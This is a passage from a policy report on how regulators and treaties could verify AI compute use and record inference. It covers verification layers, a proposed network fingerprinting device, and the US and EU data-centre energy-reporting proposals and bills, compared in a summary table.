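A domestic regulator has legal powers that make up for much of the missing technology. It can question staff, punish false statements and require companies to keep records. For most companies, it should be enough to compare the reports with outside documents and audit a sample of jobs each year. Re-running jobs is worth adding for the largest operators, starting with open models, where it is easiest. The existing counters on chips could also serve as a cross-check on companies that have no particular reason to tamper with them.

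Staff are especially important for catching wrong labels, because the people who launch a job usually know what it is for, and large AI projects involve hundreds of them. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, although success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to the company. Well before any new hardware exists, a regulator could protect and reward staff who report false returns.

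If a report is missing information, the regulator can first ask for clarification and then open a focused investigation. It has little reason to put sealed processors on every chip in the country when it could answer the question by interviewing the operations team.

Under an international agreement, a government might help its own companies hide something, which would make documents and witnesses from that country much weaker evidence. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks: security features in chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. A violator would have to defeat all six. Baker and colleagues expect it will remain possible to get around the first three, which are technical, until researchers make substantial progress.

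*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes one design for such a network device. It would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and calculate a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data change. Inspectors would receive only the hashes. Later they could pick some at random and require the operator to produce the original data, so that the computation could be re-run in a secure facility. The two sides would not need to trust any single processor, because each could observe the other's equipment through passive optical splitters.

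The device would make it hard to take the results of hidden work out of the data centre unnoticed, though it would not stop the work itself. It depends on guards and cameras to ensure there is no other cable. Nobody has built one, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. A tax authority would struggle to justify that level of surveillance for a quarterly return, but rival states might accept it as a condition of an agreement.

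Ansari argues that a single regulator gains little from a signed hardware statement that it must verify alone, but a coalition of countries with a common verification authority can use the statement as evidence across borders. The tools that a treaty needs most are the least mature, and Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a state-level deployer.

Hidden sites would be the hardest problem for a treaty on inference. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The ten sites in the earlier example would be at that limit. An operator can serve a large model from about a hundred chips, and inspectors would have little chance of finding a site that small by looking for buildings. A treaty would therefore have to track new chips from the factory and have owners declare existing ones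 at the start.

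## Which existing proposals would record inference use

No government is known to have proposed a full system of inference-use accounting, which would require operators to report regularly how much inference they run, broken down by model, site, and internal or external use. Among government proposals, energy reporting comes closest. The United States and the European Union both want to know how much electricity data centres use, and one advocacy group has asked the US to record how much of it goes to inference. Researchers have proposed measures closer to the sample return, but no legislature has taken them up.

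### The planned US survey of data centres

On 25 March 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, announced three voluntary pilot studies of energy use at data centres (EIA, 2026). It planned web surveys in Texas and Washington state, and interviews in Northern Virginia and neighbouring Washington, DC. It had identified 196 companies that operate data centres in these regions. Each participating company had to describe only one site in its region, even if it operated several.

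The questionnaire covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, "server metrics" and cooling. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren on 9 April, EIA (2026) said the topics included electricity generated on site, the type of data centre, its floor area and its power usage effectiveness (the power entering the building divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment). None of these topics separates training from inference. The server metrics might include a count of AI servers, but that would measure capacity rather than use.

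EIA planned a second round of pilots in at least three more states, to finish by 30 September, followed by a mandatory national survey. The national survey has not begun, but EIA proposed it on 27 November 2026 as Form EIA-872, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). It would cover every US data centre whose computing equipment is designed to draw at least one megawatt. An estimated 1,400 respondents would each file once a year. EIA is taking comments until 26 January 2027 and intends to run the survey later in 2027, collecting data for 2026. The form also needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal paperwork.

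The proposal describes the contents only as "energy consumption and energy-related physical and operational characteristics". An "operational characteristic" could be the share of electricity used for inference or the temperature of the server room. The notice does not list the questions or specify whether companies must answer them.

EIA estimates that its form would take all respondents a total of 12,200 hours a year, or about 8.7 hours each. The Commerce Department expected its 2024 proposal to take each company roughly 80 hours a quarter. A form that one person can complete in little more than a working day might include a single figure on inference, but is unlikely to include a separate figure for each model.

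#### A much lower threshold

The survey's coverage would suit inference far better than the compute rules do. Its one-megawatt threshold equals roughly a thousand accelerators at about one kilowatt each, whereas the 2023 order applied only to clusters of about 50,000 H100s or more. The ten 10,000-accelerator sites that fell outside the order's definition would all have to file if the survey were mandatory. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) reports that a campus of several buildings would also count if they share power and cooling, so an owner could not avoid the survey by dividing a site into smaller halls.

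But a yearly energy total contains little information about how a site uses its chips. At the rate in the sample return, the site with 100,000 accelerators would report about 890 gigawatt-hours a year. If the company moved half its training chips to serving customers, the total might shift by a few percent, because chips draw different amounts of power for training and inference. A cold winter or a new cooling system could change the total by as much.

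The survey's confidentiality rules also limit how officials could use an inference figure. EIA would publish only aggregates, under a 2018 law that protects data given for statistical purposes and generally prevents an agency from using one respondent's answers for enforcement. Energy planners could work with such data, but a safety regulator could not use it to question a company about a sudden rise in internal use.

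### Separating AI from other computing

In March 2026 Warren and Senator Josh Hawley urged EIA to require annual reports from data centres and other large users of electricity. In their letter, they asked for data on hourly, annual and peak consumption, the prices that data centres pay, and the energy used by AI servers compared with general cloud computing (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

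That comparison would show how much electricity goes to AI and how much goes to other work, such as storing email and running websites. It would still combine training and inference, because the same AI servers do both. The company in the sample return would report nearly all of its computing electricity as AI, whether it used its chips for training or inference.

The request for hourly consumption might be more useful. An analyst could make a reasonable guess from the daily pattern of demand about whether a site serves models or trains them, if it does only one. The guess would be much worse for a mixed site. A site that moved servers from inference to training at night, as DeepSeek did, might draw fairly steady power while its use changed completely.

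EIA's reply mentioned annual consumption but did not address the hourly figures or the comparison between AI and cloud work. A week later, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office published *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026). The headline was premature, since EIA had said only that it planned to develop a mandatory survey.

The senators had a stronger case about the agency's powers. They cited the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, which requires anyone operating a facility engaged in "major energy consumption" to supply the records that EIA's administrator considers necessary. This power should easily cover a question about how much electricity a site used for inference. EIA would find it harder to justify asking for token counts by model, although it could argue that it needs them to calculate energy efficiency.

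### The call to separate training from inference

The clearest request for an inference field in energy reporting came in June 2026 from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Its paper *Information Is Power*, by Maksimov, recommends that Congress direct and fund EIA to run a mandatory survey in which AI data centres report training and inference separately. The survey would also cover computing equipment, cooling, power delivery and on-site generation.

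The argument rests mainly on the needs of the electricity grid. In a training run, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and saving their progress, so a site's power demand can jump or drop in less than a second. Serving users draws less power, and demand changes more gradually as they come and go. Grid operators keep spare generation ready to cover such changes. If they hold too little, they risk blackouts, and if they hold too much, customers pay for unneeded power plants. Maksimov argues that operators could plan better if they knew which kind of work each site was doing.

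When voltage fluctuated in Virginia, 60 data centres disconnected from the grid and switched to their own generators. The sudden drop in demand forced grid operators to cut power plant output quickly to prevent wider outages. This is good evidence that grid operators need to know how data centres behave, but weaker evidence for an inference field, because safety equipment disconnected the sites and could do the same at a site running either training or inference. An annual total would also not help with changes that last less than a second. For those, Maksimov proposes that large data centres come under the grid's reliability standards and supply real-time consumption data.

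The case for better energy statistics is stronger. Estimates of the electricity behind one chatbot query run from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, partly because researchers assume different models, chips and query lengths. Companies have published little data that would resolve the difference. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of 13 large AI data centre operators in which only Google disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware. Only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres separately from the rest of the company.

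#### What the split would record

Suppose the company in the sample return had to divide its 220 gigawatt-hours between training and inference. If all accelerators draw the same power when busy and none when idle, inference uses 85 percent of the energy, or 187 gigawatt-hours, because it takes up 170 million of the 200 million busy accelerator-hours. If the company also counted generating answers during reinforcement learning as inference, the share would rise to 91 percent.

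The survey would therefore need a precise boundary between training and inference. Maksimov describes training as developing and fine-tuning models, and inference as producing outputs in response to users' prompts. Under these definitions, it is unclear how to classify outputs generated for reinforcement learning, or agents that work on the company's own research without user prompts.

The split would not show internal use. If the company moved 20 million accelerator-hours from customers to its research agents, both energy figures would stay about the same. The figures also would not identify the models. The proposal would give an environmental regulator most of the information it needs, but it would be of little use to someone following AI research.

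Data centre owners who lease out space may be unable to answer the question, so EIA would have to either let them pass it on to their tenants or send the tenants a separate form.

### Bills in Congress

#### Reports from sites above 50 megawatts

Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced a bill in June 2026 that would require large AI data centres to report their environmental effects to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year. The Senate version, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026), uses the word "inference" once, in its definition of an AI data centre. A site qualifies if it has a capacity or peak load above 50 megawatts and runs equipment for AI "inference, training, pre-training, fine-tuning, or deployment at scale".

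This is clearer than the 2023 order, which measured a cluster by its capacity "for training AI". An operator whose chips could only serve models could not argue that it was exempt. But the reports would not include a total for inference. The EPA would write guidelines covering electricity use and capacity, sources of power, performance per watt, water, pollution, electronic waste and noise.

The entry closest to a record of inference use is "carbon intensity per task". If a chat takes 0.4 watt-hours and the local grid emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the entry is 0.16 grams, whether the site handles a million chats a day or a billion. An official could divide the site's total emissions by this figure to get the number of tasks, but that works only if the tasks all use similar amounts of energy, and the energy for a single AI task can vary more than a thousandfold.

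The EPA could improve on this if the bill passed. The guidelines must explain how to report electricity use, and the bill doesn't prevent the agency from asking for training and inference separately. The agency may also choose to cover "other positive and negative impacts of artificial intelligence use". These provisions are a reasonable basis for asking how much energy inference uses, but a weak one for asking which unreleased models a company runs.

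The high threshold is a larger weakness. A site of 10,000 accelerators draws only about 10 megawatts, so an owner could spread inference over ten such sites without filing. The definition does include groups of facilities on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites", and an official might argue that a fibre link makes two distant buildings "connected". A court would probably read "connected" more narrowly, because the words before it describe neighbouring land.

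According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), a 2024 version of the bill would have created only a voluntary system. The new bill would let the EPA fine an operator whose report was six months late. It was still in committee in late November and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Barragán sits on one of the House committees responsible for the bill, and Democrats will control the House from January, so a new version has a better chance of a hearing.

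#### Ownership, water and local effects

Representative Eugene Vindman introduced the Data Center Oversight Act, H.R. 10950, on 29 October 2026. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026) reports that EIA would collect and publish information on existing and proposed data centres, including their owners, their energy and water use, and the costs that might reach other utility customers. Companies would also have to disclose whether the owners had signed confidentiality agreements with public officials, and whether the site is within 1,000 feet of a home, school, hospital or national park.

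These are questions that a neighbour or a county board would ask. The account mentions no entry for training or inference. It describes much stronger penalties than the EPA bill's, with fines of up to $1 million a day for missing, incomplete or misleading reports. A fine of that size might get accurate answers even from a leading AI developer, and an inference-use rule would need a similar penalty.

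#### Electricity sold to data centres

The bill closest to becoming law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, would place the reporting duty on electricity companies. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, cites a Senate fact sheet according to which utilities would have to separately report the electricity they sell to data centres. 商傳媒 reports that Congress completed passage on 1 December and that the Act requires EIA to add computing sites to Form EIA-861, which utilities already file each year. The account of the final vote comes from this single news report.

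The utilities' figures would be an independent check on how many chips a company declares, but not on what the chips are used for. They would also leave out electricity that a data centre generates for itself, so EIA would still need its own survey to get the total.

#### Other energy bills

Other bills would collect or standardise the same kind of data. The U.S. Congress' *Data Center Resource Disclosure Act* (2026), introduced in July, would have a Commerce Department official survey data centres' resource use. The Clean Cloud Act of 2025 would let the EPA and EIA collect figures on the annual electricity use of data centres and cryptocurrency mines, as the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* explains.

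The third proposal could help with definitions. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9372, Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act* summarises a bill that would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards for the US government, to improve how companies and agencies measure data centres' energy and water use. The committee approved the bill 34 to 1 in June (Davidson, 2026, *House committee advances data center study bill*). The summary does not mention inference, but any survey that separates inference from training needs an agreed way to divide a site's electricity between them, and the institute would be a sensible place to develop one.

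### The EU's data centre database

The EU already has a mandatory scheme like the one EIA is planning. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364 requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, or very roughly 500 accelerators, to report each year to a European database. They report the site's total energy use and how much of it goes to computing equipment, along with water, renewable energy, reused heat, server and storage capacity, and the volume of data entering and leaving.

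The regulation as adopted has no entry for AI, training or inference. Its closest measure of use is data traffic, which is a very poor measure for language models. An answer of 1,000 tokens is about four kilobytes, so one four-gigabyte film produces as much outgoing traffic as a million answers. An agent could work inside the data centre for a week and send out only a short summary.

Europe therefore collects two sets of data that officials cannot link. The AI Act's documentation form covers a model and the computation it needs for one benchmark task, while the database covers a building and its electricity use. Neither record shows which sites serve which models. Adding an entry to the database for the electricity used by AI inference would be a modest change, but officials would still need the operator's own records to identify the models.

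### Adding inference to a capability score

Researchers concerned that training thresholds miss some capable systems have suggested adding inference to the measure. One form of this idea gives each system a score, S, which is a weighted sum of two logarithms:

S = a × log(training operations) + b × log(inference operations per task)

The logarithms reflect a common finding that each tenfold increase in computation brings a roughly similar improvement. The weights a and b show how much improvement a tenfold increase in each kind of computation brings.

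With base-10 logarithms, and with a set to 1 and b to 0.5, a model trained with 10^26 operations that uses 10^15 operations to answer a question scores 26 + 7.5, or 33.5. A model trained with 10^24 operations gets the same score if it uses 10^19 operations on the question (24 + 9.5). A rule with a threshold of 33 would cover both systems, while a training threshold of 10^25 would cover only the first. The combined score therefore accounts for Ansari's hypothetical case, in which extra inference makes up for a hundredfold reduction in training. The weights are hard to choose because extra reasoning helps much more with a mathematics problem than with recalling a fact.

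However, the score rates a system and does not measure how much anyone uses it. A model that uses 10^19 operations per question scores 33.5 whether it answers one question or a billion. A regulator could replace the per-task figure in the formula with the year's total inference, but doubling that total would raise the score by only 0.15. Adding logarithms is also equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, so an official could not subtract the score from a company's computing capacity to find the remainder.

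Such a score could still determine who has to file. A developer would then have to file if its model was below the training threshold but performed very well with long reasoning.

### Proposals on internal use

The compute distribution that Chan and colleagues suggest is the research proposal closest to the sample return. For the company in that return, external deployment would be about 69 percent of the accelerator-hours, internal inference about 8 percent and evaluation a little over 1 percent.

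Percentages alone do not give the amount of use. If the company doubled its fleet and kept the same distribution, its internal inference would double while the entry stayed at 8 percent. An official who also had a capacity report could multiply the two to get the hours, which is one of the better arguments for keeping capacity reports alongside any new rule.

The distribution still does not record models, tokens or sites, so it would not show that all the AI research and evaluation in the sample return ran on an unreleased model. The measures in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* are meant for assessing risk. Neither that paper nor Ansari's taxonomy sets out a full return that companies would have to file.

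A regulation under the FRONTIER Act could require very large developers to attach the distribution to the reports they would file anyway.

### Draft international agreements

International proposals go furthest in registering hardware and monitoring its use. A detailed example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants to halt the development of AI more capable than humans. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Countries would register clusters with more computing power than about 16 H100s and let inspectors monitor how owners use them.

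This threshold is low enough that the register would include nearly every site able to serve a large model, since running DeepSeek's full model takes at least about 16 H100s. Many of these sites fall below the thresholds of the US and EU energy schemes.

The draft's numerical limits apply to training. Inspectors would have to recognise inference to rule out a prohibited training run, and reinforcement learning is again the hard case. But they could recognise inference without counting the tokens or recording whether a customer or a research agent received them.

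Any treaty that relied on compute accounting would have to make companies declare their inference, because inspectors could not otherwise tell an undeclared service from a hidden training run. The declarations would need enough detail for inspectors to check the compute hours. A treaty designed only to limit training could therefore produce the most complete record of inference that exists. Only inspectors would see it, though, and they would have no need to add it up by purpose.

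No government has adopted a draft of this kind, but a domestic regulator would not need to wait for a treaty to require that every large workload be declared.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who reports | Quantity | Inference field | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA pilots | Data centre companies, voluntarily | Electricity, energy sources, server metrics and cooling | None among the published topics | Began in March 2026; EIA planned to finish by September |
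| Form EIA-872 | Data centres of 1 megawatt or more | Annual energy use and operating characteristics | Unknown, because EIA has not listed the questions | Proposed; comments due by 26 January 2027 |
| Warren and Hawley's request | Data centres and other large electricity users | Hourly, annual and peak energy; AI servers against cloud work | None; AI servers include training | EIA has not taken up the comparison |
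| Maksimov's recommendation | Data centres | Energy by equipment and workload | Yes, inference separate from training | Call for legislation |
| Beyer and Barragán bill | Operators of AI sites above 50 megawatts | Energy, water, pollution and waste | None; carbon per task is a rate | In committee; lapses in January 2027 |
| Data Center Oversight Act | Data centre operators | Ownership, energy, water and costs | None in Edwards' account | Introduced October 2026 |
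| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Electricity utilities | Electricity sold to data centres | None in press accounts | Passed the Senate; reportedly passed Congress on 1 December |
| EU data centre database | Data centres of 500 kilowatts or more | Energy, water, capacity and data traffic | None | In force |
| Capability score | No regular reporter | Rating based on training and inference per task | Yes, per task; no total | Research idea |
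| Compute distribution (Chan and colleagues) | AI developers | Share of compute by activity | Yes, internal and external; not by model or site | Research proposal |
| Draft superintelligence agreement | Countries and owners of registered clusters | Chips held and how owners use them | Monitoring could identify inference; limits apply to training | Research draft |

None of these proposals is a full regime for recording inference use. The compute distribution is the best partial measure, and Maksimov calls for one that would cover only energy. Some of the other proposals leave inference out, as far as their published contents show. The rest measure it only for a single task or as a by-product of looking for training.

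This conclusion is firmer for published legal texts than for proposals still being drafted. EIA could yet include inference in its questionnaire, and a ministry may have an unreleased draft. The EIA survey is also the only place where an outsider can ask for an inference field now, without a new law. A comment filed by 26 January could propose adding one question about how much of the site's electricity went to running trained AI models, with generation for training listed separately.
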